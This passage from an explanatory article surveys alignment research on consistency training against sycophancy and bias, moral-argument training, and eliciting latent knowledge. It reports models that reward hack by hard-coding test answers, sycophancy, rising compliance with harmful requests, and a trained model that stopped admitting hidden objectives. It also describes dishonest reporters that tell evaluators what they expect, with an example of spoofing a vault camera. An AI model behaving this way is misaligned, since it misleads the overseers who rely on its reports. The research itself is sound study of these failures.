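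The reference can also come from a prompt with more information than the training prompt. To teach models to give safety warnings, Han and colleagues included a relevant safety fact in the frozen copy's prompt but not in the prompt for the model being trained. For example, the copy's prompt might include the fact that honey can be dangerous for babies, while the other prompt contains only a question about baby food. OPCT did better than the supervised version on two of three models and matched it on the third.

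*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a technique for scoring answers without an answer key. In its original form, the technique favours answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

### Swapping the political side or the social group

A developer can test fairness in much the same way, by repeating a request with only the political side or the social group changed. Suppose one user asks what salary a nurse called Emily should request, and another asks the same about an equally experienced nurse called Mohammed. A program can compare the two figures. It can also check whether a model writes a speech for raising income tax but refuses to write one for cutting it. If the model writes both, a judge has to compare how persuasive they are, and the judge may have political leanings.

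These swaps often lack a neutral version to use as the reference. For the nurses, a developer could remove the name and train the model to give the same figure with either name. The speeches have no neutral version because a speech has to argue for something. Chua and colleagues describe the same limitation for multiple-choice questions, whose options always have some order. It also applies to moral verdicts that change when the options are reordered. A developer could still penalise the gap between the two versions, but the model could close it by refusing both requests or by writing two equally poor speeches.

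The replies don't need to match word for word, and two good speeches on opposite sides of an issue should differ. Africa and Mani cite a method called Rate Matching Consistency Training, which compares how often a behaviour occurs instead of comparing whole replies. In politics, such a method could require similar refusal rates for requests from the left and the right.

Different answers are justified when the swapped detail changes what a good answer would be. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain, but not when the patient is a man. If a court has convicted one party's mayor of bribery and nobody has accused the other party's mayor, questions about their honesty should get different answers. Training a model to answer both alike would make it less truthful without making it fairer.

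One way to investigate a suspicious difference is to state the relevant facts in both prompts. Suppose a model recommends a smaller loan for an applicant from one ethnic group, apparently because it assumes a lower income. If both prompts state the same income, savings and debts, that assumption can't explain any remaining gap, which then looks like bias.

People still have to decide which facts a model may use before a program can enforce that rule. Young men have more serious car accidents than young women on average, so a model that estimates insurance prices could use sex to make its estimates more accurate. Whether a careful young man should pay more because of other men's accidents is a question of fairness, which people can't settle by looking at accident records.

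### Training models that already misbehave

Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean prompt, so their reference replies were good ones. Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They fine-tuned seven open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 misaligned models with one of four failures:

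- **Sycophancy:** The models trained on about 20 divisor problems in which the user was right and the model agreed. They then accepted wrong answers too, 77.6% of the time on average.
- **Reward hacking:** The models learned tricks such as writing a program that contains the answers to its own tests. They used such tricks in 76.1% of test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** The models trained on risky financial advice and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, 18.0% of the time.
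- **Spurious correlations:** In the restaurant reviews used for training, the word "ambiance" appeared only with positive ratings. The models followed this pattern in 40.3% of test reviews where it was misleading.

Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods. Besides BCT and ACT, they used five that have the model produce its own training answers:

- **Self-confidence:** The model writes three answers and keeps the one whose tokens it considers most probable.
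- **Diverse decoding:** The model produces three answers by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- **Multi-view:** The model answers directly, with reasoning and in a structured format. It keeps the direct answer if a judge finds that at least one of the others agrees.
- **Self-refinement:** The model drafts an answer and then improves it.
- **Self-rewarding:** The model rates its own answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the rating attached.

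These five methods use a looser idea of consistency than giving the same answer to both prompts in a pair. The last two, for example, make the model agree with its own later assessment. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method reduced the failure, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. A method with no systematic effect would score about 50%.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlations | Sycophancy |
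|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% | 45% | 28% | 12% |
| Diverse decoding | 80% | 38% | 61% | 42% |
| Multi-view | 44% | 74% | 36% | 20% |
| Self-refinement | 80% | 76% | 48% | 24% |
| Self-rewarding | 40% | 68% | 60% | 24% |
| BCT | 95% | 95% | 70% | 35% |
| ACT | 100% | 95% | 30% | 10% |

When the largest models are included, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Spurious correlations fell in half the runs, as expected by chance. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs overall, and the five methods that generate answers reduced it in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. On average, ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, while the other methods' average changes ranged from a 1.7-point fall to a 7.8-point rise. Results varied widely from run to run.

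Models trained with BCT and ACT had impressive results on reward hacking, but they also lost much of their general ability, which may have made them worse at cheating. They averaged 25.7% and 28.2% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%, compared with roughly 52% for the other five methods.

Less reward hacking did not mean that the models were safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests where higher scores are worse, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

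The results also depend on the starting model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version but left it almost unchanged in the version already trained with human feedback. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, whereas it usually fell on smaller models. Ten runs are too few to reliably predict what will happen to large models, but the result is a reason to test them separately.

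### When picking the top-scored answer makes things worse

Several of these methods have a model write multiple answers, score them and train on the best. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scored answers are more likely to be misaligned, the top-scored answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as one picked at random, and adding candidates never lowers that risk. Both results reverse if higher-scored answers are less likely to be misaligned.

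Suppose half of a model's answers are warm and score high, while the rest are blunt and score low, and that 40% of the warm answers and 20% of the blunt ones are sycophantic. A single answer is sycophantic 30% of the time. With three candidates, the chance that all are blunt is 1/8, so the chosen answer is sycophantic with probability

7/8 × 0.4 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.375.

With eight candidates, this rises to just under 0.4.

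The proof generalises the example. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. The highest of k scores stays below a given value only if all k scores do, so the top score tends to rise with k. If η never decreases as s rises, a higher top score cannot lower the expected risk, and if η is constant, selecting the top answer leaves the risk unchanged.

Higher reward scores sometimes go with sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on MMLU questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer in 21.9% to 55.3% of the cases where they had otherwise preferred the correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same kind of selection, in which having more candidates makes it possible to select answers with higher rewards.

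In most of Africa and Mani's tests, however, η was nearly flat, with the share of misaligned answers usually varying by less than 10 points between low and high scores. The proposition therefore predicts little change, but some failures changed a great deal. In a test on reward hacking, self-rewarding worked best with a single candidate, when there was nothing to select, and had no effect with eight.

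Africa and Mani attribute most of the change to distribution shift. As a group, the new training answers differ from what the model usually writes, so training on them changes the model whether or not anyone selects among them. They tested this by training models on the single answer produced by taking the most likely token at each step. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as many more elaborate methods.

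Africa and Mani think that consistency training tends to remove unstable failures and strengthen stable ones. For example, suppose a model solves a task honestly in 30% of tries and uses each of seven tricks in 10%. It cheats 70% of the time, but its most common answer is honest, so training on that answer would reduce cheating. If a model instead opens 70% of its replies with the same praise, this training would increase the praise. In line with this, Africa and Mani found that the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy, where the answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

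Distribution shift is a weaker explanation for the rise in sycophancy. Training on the most likely answer lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while four of the five answer-generating methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Selecting or revising answers therefore probably contributed, although only one of these differences was statistically significant. When an outside reward model chose the answers, sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 1.5 points.

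### The quality of the reference

Africa and Mani found that BCT and ACT usually increased sycophancy, while Irpan and colleagues found that they reduced it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Their models were already sycophantic, so the replies to clean prompts often contained the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

That explanation is plausible but doesn't quite fit the divisor pair, since the clean prompt includes no suggestion for the model to accept. The models' loss of ability may also have made them worse at correcting a user. And the two divisor prompts end in different words, so they suit ACT poorly as Irpan and colleagues designed it.

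Irpan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of reference answers matters. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on loaded prompts with two different sets of reference answers. When trained on its own answers, the model avoided sycophancy 89.2% of the time and scored 89.1% on MMLU. When trained on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it avoided sycophancy 81.4% of the time and scored 66.4% on MMLU, both lower than before training.

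The evidence therefore supports consistency training only if the reference answers are good, because the model learns to match them. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe if it already behaved badly on clean prompts. A developer has to check the reference answers before training, using a verifier where one exists and a judge elsewhere. For example, if a model gives poor advice about lending money to an unreliable brother, training it to ignore what the user hopes to hear will only make it give everyone the same poor advice.

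## Training moral argument without an answer key

Consistency training needs a good answer to copy, and for many moral questions people can't agree on one. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried rewarding the quality of a model's arguments instead, on the theory that a model that argues well will also judge well (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity*). After training, the model's verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but the model was no better at resisting a user's point of view and was worse at finding the moral of a fable.

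### What a logic solver can check

The training dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 dilemmas from these novels and translated each into a premise describing the situation and two duties, all written as logical statements. A logic solver then checked that each duty was compatible with the premise and that the two duties together were not. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

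The theft of bread in *Les Misérables* can be written as a dilemma that passes the solver's check. The premise is that a child is starving and the family has no legal way to get food. One duty is to steal bread if a child is starving, and the other is not to steal bread. Each duty is consistent with the premise, but fulfilling both would mean stealing the bread and not stealing it. The translation is easy to get wrong. The instructions for Gemma-4 31B use this story as their example but list the theft as a fact in the premise. The second duty then contradicts the premise, so the example would fail the check.

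The check removes dilemmas that have an easy compromise, because a model could use the compromise to avoid the hard choice. But the solver uses only the logical statements, which were themselves written by a model. If the novel mentions a neighbour who would share her bread and the translation leaves her out, the dilemma still passes.

The solver also can't determine which duty matters more, because the translation treats both as absolute. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest giving the duties weights. A program could then calculate the better action, but someone would have to choose the weights, and weighing a child's hunger against a baker's property is most of the moral question. *MoralReason* (2025) instead uses an ethical framework chosen in advance. It reports that reinforcement learning moved a model's decisions towards utilitarianism or deontology, but had little success with virtue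 ethics. Such a reward measures agreement with the chosen framework, which people may reject.

### A tournament with the model as its own judge

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue each dilemma from five ethical frameworks:

- Kantian deontology, which is based on duties that hold whatever the consequences
- Utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest overall well-being
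- Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
- Care ethics, which starts from people's responsibilities to those who depend on them
- Social contract theory, which looks for rules that people could agree to live by

This gave 780 training prompts. For each one, the model wrote eight answers and then judged all 28 pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It considered 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the argument would persuade its audience and whether it rebuts likely objections. Only its verdict on overall quality counted towards the reward.

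If the judge preferred a different argument after the swap, the program scored the pair as a tie. It then estimated a strength s for each argument, using a formula that allows for ties:

chance that argument i beats argument j = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + ν × e^sⱼ).

The number ν, which is greater than 1, determines how common ties are. If ν were 2, two equally strong arguments would each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. The program subtracted a penalty from the scores of answers longer than the average of the eight, and trained the model towards answers that scored above the average of the other seven.

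The rule about ties applies to the order in which the judge reads two arguments. The model got no reward for reaching the same verdict when the options in a dilemma were swapped. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured this consistency separately, on dilemmas the model had not seen in training.

The reward didn't favour any particular answer to a dilemma either. All eight answers in a group argued from the same framework, so a strong utilitarian case for stealing the bread and a strong Kantian case against it could each win its own tournament. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that the method could produce persuasive excuses for a verdict chosen in advance.

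### Does the judge recognise a good argument?

To find out, they tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people and rated by crowd workers. Before training, Gemma-4 4B gave a clear verdict on about two-thirds of the pairs, choosing the same argument whichever one it was shown first. In 78.5% of those pairs, it chose the argument people had rated higher. Agreement rose from 55.0% for pairs with similar human ratings to 93.3% for pairs whose ratings were furthest apart.

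Gemma-4 31B agreed with people only slightly more often, at 80.4%, but gave a clear verdict on 89% of the pairs. The small judge's main weakness was therefore that the order of the arguments affected its verdicts. The tie rule keeps many of these unreliable verdicts from favouring either argument.

These tests show that the judge rates arguments much as people do. The crowd workers rated how good the arguments were, so the tests don't show that the better-rated argument has the right conclusion. No one checked the judge's verdicts on the model's own answers against human ratings.

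### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used three sets of test questions. MoralChoice contains two-option dilemmas, some with a clear answer and some ambiguous. ELEPHANT uses posts from people seeking advice about everyday conflicts. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options.

The table also shows results from putting four worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. The examples were either random or chosen to discourage the failure in question. The figures are percentages, and lower is better except in the last row.

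| Measure | Before training | After training | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when options swap, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Verdict reverses when options swap, clear dilemmas | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
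| Finds the moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

Training more than halved the reversals on ambiguous dilemmas. The model also gave more direct advice, though it recognised slightly more of the dilemmas as ambiguous. But it became less consistent when judging arguments. On pairs of arguments written by people, the share where its preference changed with the order in which they were presented rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

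Moral sycophancy here means siding with whoever tells the story. If two flatmates quarrel over a broken lamp and each describes the quarrel, a sycophantic model tells both that they were in the right. This happened in almost half the cases, both before and after training. It is also a kind of inconsistency, since the verdict changes with the narrator. Training made the model less sensitive to the order of the options, which is also irrelevant, but barely changed its sensitivity to who was narrating.

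A model can also fail by accepting the user's framing. For example, if a user asks how to make her selfish sister apologise, the model might draft a demand for an apology without considering whether the sister was selfish. The trained model accepted the user's framing more often by its own assessment, and Gemma-4 31B's ratings also showed an increase, from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two judges have very different standards, so the direction of the change is more reliable than either judge's rate.

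De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the user's premise because that is the easiest way to reach one. They have not tested whether reaching verdicts and accepting the user's premise increase together during training. The worked examples made the model more direct and much more willing to accept the user's framing, which fits their suggestion.

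The examples also show that stability under reordering proves little. Even random examples, which change no parameters, lowered the reversal rate on ambiguous dilemmas below the trained model's. The chosen examples also reduced sycophancy, but they led the model to call 32 of 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, up from five.

### What the reward taught the model

The training changed how the model wrote. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared its answers on the first and second passes through the dilemmas. "Must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the framework, while "because" and "although" became rarer. The model gave fewer reasons, conceded fewer points, and more often stated what people ought to do. Of the features that changed consistently, "must" and "should" were the most strongly associated with a higher reward.

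The words "can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every framework except the Kantian one, so the new style was not simply a way to sound certain. The model's answers did not shift toward one philosophy either, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in answers to Kantian prompts.

The average answer also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the length penalty. The penalty compares the eight answers with one another, so it has no effect when all eight get longer together.

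In the main run, training adjusted only the visible answer, not the reasoning before it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reasoning included, and again with computer-generated dilemmas instead of ones from novels. Both versions were about as stable under reordering as the main one, but their sycophancy was 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points higher, respectively. The generated dilemmas produced nearly the same style, so the style came from the reward and not from the novels' nineteenth-century prose. Including the reasoning recovered 2.1 points of accuracy on the fables but raised acceptance of the user's framing by a further 5.8 points.

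In all three runs, therefore, verdicts became more consistent, but moral judgment did not improve. Each was a single run of one small model acting as its own judge, and training with a stronger or separate judge might have a different effect. The drop in accuracy on fables is also open to dispute, because MORABLES accepts only one moral per fable, and a thoughtful reader could draw a lesson about either persistence or arrogance from the tortoise and the hare.

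### Measuring moral self-consistency

Swapping options is a narrow test. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in models' responses about the same situation. In one scenario, a woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. Each of the four scenarios had nine prompts, three each in the language of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, for a total of 36.

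Three small open models from Mistral, OpenAI and Meta answered them. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which can express that something is obligatory or merely permissible. For each combination of model, scenario and ethical framework, Nokhiz and colleagues then compared the three answers in pairs. Two answers conflict if, for example, an action is a duty in one and its opposite is permitted in the other.

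They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate comes from seven contradictions in nine pairs, all about the woman with dementia and all in the language of deontology. Across the whole experiment, their tables add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even that may be too high. The prompts about the woman differed in more than wording, since one was about whether it was right to lie to her and another was about whether it was right to tell her the truth. In the published example of a contradiction, the right choice depended on motives and consequences in one answer, and on long-term effects and weighing honesty against harm in the other. A sensible person could give both answers. As with the dilemmas from novels, translating the text into logic takes judgment, even though the logic itself is exact.

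Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoided translation by giving models a single action to take or decline. In one scenario, a customer service agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already refused one because of the cost. Libert and colleagues worded each scenario five ways, with the same morally relevant facts, and ran each version 100 times. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since replaced by newer versions. For eight of the nine, the wording alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points.

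Models were much more stable in other tests. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models ten dilemmas in two wordings each, and each model gave the same verdict under both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material. On an automated measure of similarity in meaning, the two lists for the same case scored 0.80 to 0.86 on average, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

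The results conflict less than they appear to. Kilov and colleagues asked models what mattered in a case, and a model can notice the same considerations each time while weighing them differently. Their program might also miss small but important changes, and they point out that a model giving the same generic list for every case would appear perfectly stable. Libert and colleagues chose situations in which both actions were defensible, where a small push is most likely to change a decision. The DeepMind results are consistent with this, since reversals were far more common on ambiguous dilemmas than on clear ones.

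van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found it too, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four older models changed their verdicts most often in ambiguous cases. Small edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, not much more than asking the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's jargon changed 24.3%. The format of the question mattered more still. When the researchers changed whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, or where the instructions appeared, verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

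### When a verdict should stay the same

Suppose a dilemma has two options and one is better. If a model changes its choice when the order of the options is swapped, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, and we can know this without knowing which option is better. If the model does this on a share f of the dilemmas, at least f/2 of its verdicts are wrong. The DeepMind training reduced this minimum from about 7% to about 3%.

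But the model could be wrong both times on every dilemma where its verdict didn't reverse, so the fraction of wrong verdicts could be as high as 1 − f/2. That maximum rose from about 93% to about 97%. Fewer reversals guarantee fewer errors of one kind, but the remaining verdicts may still be wrong. And if both options are equally good, a reversal isn't an error.

There are still good ethical and practical reasons to want consistency. Nokhiz and colleagues argue that the main ethical traditions all assume it: deontology requires rules that apply to everyone, utilitarianism requires a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics treats integrity of character as important. Libert and colleagues add that if a model's decisions depend on wording, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will respond when a customer phrases the same request differently.

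Some changes to a case should change the verdict, as with the fairness tests that swap social groups. A model that always tells the truth is consistent, but it would tell the woman with dementia every morning that her husband has died, and she would grieve each time. Comforting her while telling a healthy widow the truth would be more humane, but it would fail a consistency test that treated the two women as equivalent.

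It can be hard to decide which differences matter even when the events stay the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat the point of view as a clue to the social situation. That may be reasonable, since people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out. Some of the changed verdicts in their test may reflect sensible caution about a one-sided account, while others may reflect bias toward a sympathetic narrator.

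Libert and colleagues try to measure both how stable a model's advice is and whether it changes when it should. In the upgrade scenario, they raised the price from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. A model may stop recommending the upgrade at some point, but it shouldn't start again as the price rises further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often at first, but more often again at the highest price.

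They also added facts that settled each dilemma, sometimes in favour of acting and sometimes against. Their overall score is

(S × M × D × P)^¼,

where S measures stability across wordings, M whether verdicts move in one direction as the stakes rise, D how far the model is from tossing a coin, and P how well it responds when the added facts settle the matter. P is 1 for perfect responses and 0 for being right half the time, and negative values count as 0. A model that always declined to act would score 1 on the first three. But it would be right in only half of the settled cases, so P and the overall score would both be 0.

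The score therefore penalises complete rigidity, but a partly rigid model can still score well. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on giving the customer specific details even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. It still scored 0.81 overall in that scenario, the highest of the nine models. Libert and colleagues worry that training on the score could favour firm rules with a few explicit exceptions over attention to context. They recommend using it to test models, not as a reward, until someone has studied the effects of such training.

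## Beliefs and motives that no reward can check directly

Some moral questions have no answer key because people disagree about the answer. Other questions have a definite answer that a model may know but its trainers can't find out. A model that runs a company's computers, for example, may have evidence of a break-in that no employee has noticed. The trainers can't reward it for reporting the break-in if they don't know whether there was one. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report its beliefs in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge."

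### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly, and many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. The best-looking video might come from a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

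To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that a picture will cover the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, including clumsy tampering. They have to hope that it also answers correctly when the tampering is too clever for them to detect.

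Two different reporters would have the same training loss because both answer every simple case correctly. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a plan leaves the diamond missing but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

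More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A more capable security system might find plans that fool those cameras too, so the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it.

### A weather reporter that can't see the sun

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this story mathematically. Its main example is a model that reads the temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check an answer about the temperature against the station's report. But the station doesn't record sunshine, so the model has to infer it from the other measurements, and the developers have no record to check its answer against.

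They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for the model's decision and its reward. Arrows run from the sunshine to the measurements and from there to the model's answer. None runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

Having the same data as the model doesn't always help. In another of their examples, a drone sends its laser scans to a human operator. The drone can use them to judge the shape and distance of objects, but the operator can't make sense of them.

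Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the model's beliefs. They represent these beliefs as the model's own version of the causal diagram, which may differ from the true one, and they don't assume that the model is conscious.

### When rewarding truth also rewards honesty

Developers usually can't read a model's beliefs, but they can sometimes reward the model for being right, which gives it a reason to be honest. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but wrong. Suppose he earns 1 point for each call that a perfect video review later confirms. Agreeing with the linesmen earns him 0.99 points on average and contradicting them earns 0.01, so he does best by reporting what he believes.

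This also works for a referee with false beliefs. If he wrongly thinks that the linesmen have taken bribes, he expects more points for overruling them. In general, an answer's expected reward is the probability the model assigns to it, so the answer the model considers most probable always has the highest expected reward.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to determine the answer. Such a model's best guess is always right, so reporting that guess is the same policy as telling the truth. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the model's answer doesn't change the things that determine its reward.

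For less capable models, the incentive alone doesn't determine what they learn, because training strengthens any answer that scores well. A model might come to believe the answers that are rewarded, or it might just learn which answers score well. When GPT-4.1 was trained on correct answers to questions it reliably got wrong, it largely stopped admitting hidden objectives, perhaps because it had learned to give answers it didn't believe.

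The evaluator's mistakes also affect the reward. Suppose the weather model assigns an 80% probability to the sun having been shining, and the evaluator gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. Answering "sunny" earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on average, and answering "not sunny" earns 0.26. The random errors lower the average reward for the honest answer from 0.8 to 0.74, but it still earns more than the dishonest one.

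Predictable errors are worse. If the evaluator assumes that freezing days are never sunny, the model gets more reward by answering "not sunny" on every freezing day, even when it is confident that the day is sunny. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that gets the highest possible reward is dishonest, because it has to reproduce those mistakes.

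### Two policies that agree on every checked question

Suppose now that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, because on every training day anyone could tell from the measurements whether the sun was out. A model could follow either of two policies for answering the question about sunshine. The honest reporter gives the answer it thinks is most likely to be true, and the predictor of verdicts gives the answer it expects the evaluator to mark correct.

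On a warm, dry day after training, smoke from a distant forest fire hides the sun. The model infers from the unusually slow rise in temperature that something blocked the sunlight, but the evaluator would see only that the day was warm and dry.

| Day | What the model believes | What the evaluator would conclude | Honest reporter | Predictor of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry (in training) | Sunny | Sunny | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
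| Cool and wet (in training) | Not sunny | Not sunny | "Not sunny" | "Not sunny" |
| Warm, dry and smoky (after training) | Not sunny | Sunny | "Not sunny" | "Sunny" |

The two policies give the same answers and receive the same rewards on the training data, so a training method that uses only answers and rewards can't distinguish them. Training for longer or on more easy days doesn't help.

The impossibility theorem generalizes this. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A training method that doesn't distinguish between models that do equally well in training may then produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one, so it can't guarantee honesty even with perfect feedback.

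In their proof, Friedl and colleagues define two goals, one that rewards the truest available answer and one that rewards matching the evaluator. Because the same behaviour is best for both goals wherever the evaluator is right, a model could have learned either one. Where the evaluator is wrong, the best behaviour for one goal is the worst for the other.

The same thing could happen with software. If engineers train a model to label code correct or incorrect, using only code they can judge reliably, it might learn to recognise bugs in general or only the bugs that the engineers would find. The difference appears only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to find.

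### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the model is honest, but it doesn't give how likely a dishonest model is. A method that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000 would still be consistent with the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the training method is "indifferent" between two models, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem would not apply if developers knew that their method could not produce a predictor of verdicts, but it would still apply if the method only made honest models more likely. The assumption that training might produce either policy almost immediately implies that honesty isn't certain. The useful part of the result is its exact description of two policies that perfect feedback can't distinguish.

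The models in the theorem are also idealised because they choose the best policy for their goal under every change in their surroundings, which no real model does. A real model might report honestly on some subjects and predict verdicts on others. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they do not address the problem of translating between different concepts.

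Developers who discover the smoky days can add them to training with correct labels. This removes one disagreement between the two policies, but the theorem still applies if any others remain.

Two experiments give some reason to hope that the effects of training extend to cases no reward can check. Calibration training improved confidence estimates on unfamiliar questions, and training GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors led it to reveal hidden objectives. But researchers could check the answers in both experiments, so neither shows how a model would answer a question that nobody could check.

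### Is honesty the simpler policy?

Training tends to find some solutions more easily than others, even when they score equally well. If it favours simple policies and honesty is simpler than predicting verdicts, honest models should be common.

The hopeful argument in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* is that a capable model already has a detailed picture of the world, and there may be a simple way to put it into words. Its author has the impression that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect models to generalise in this way once they are smart enough. Predicting verdicts seems roundabout by comparison, because the model has to work out what someone else would think.

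A model that already predicts people for other reasons can reuse that ability to predict how a human would answer a question. Language models learn to predict people in their first training, which consists of predicting text that people wrote. *A problem and three ideas* gives an example with invented numbers. The honest policy might take 10,000 bits to describe, because it needs a dictionary that connects the model's concepts to ordinary language. Predicting human answers might take only 1,000 bits, because the model already represents people who speak that language. If each extra bit makes a policy half as likely, the honest policy is less likely by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰.

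A reader of the essay objected that neural networks don't learn by choosing among descriptions of different lengths, so the comparison is at best a rough guide. For real neural networks, the essay instead treats standard training as favoring parameters close to their starting values.

Labelling errors could outweigh even a large simplicity advantage for honesty. Suppose the honest policy were 9,000 bits simpler than a policy that predicts the evaluators' verdicts. Each time the evaluators make a predictable mistake, the predictor might give their answer a probability of 99%, while the honest policy gives it 1%. That favours the predictor by log₂(99), or about 6.6 bits. About 1,400 such mistakes, a small number in a training set with millions of answers, would cancel the honest policy's advantage.

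Another difficulty is that a model and a person may use different concepts. The vault's predictor might represent the contents of every point in space, while its owner thinks in terms of "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* suggests that the simplest way to translate may be for the model to generate a video of what it expects and then work out which human description fits the video. That policy leaves out anything the camera can't show, even though it doesn't set out to please an evaluator.

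*A problem and three ideas* proposes a way to reduce the disadvantage. One model would learn to give both the true answer and the predicted human answer, under the condition that the two agree on the training questions. What the model learns about language to give the true answer would also help it predict how people talk, which would offset the bits needed for the dictionary. In the essay's example, this recovers 10,000 bits and makes the two kinds of policy about equally easy to learn.

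To favour honesty further, developers would use a quick labelling process and a more careful one, and add questions that the quick one gets wrong. A model that had learned to predict the quick labels would fail on these questions. It could still learn to predict the careful labels, but the author hopes this would be harder than answering truthfully. The author calls the scheme a work in progress and doubts that its details will last.

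### Using what goes on inside the model

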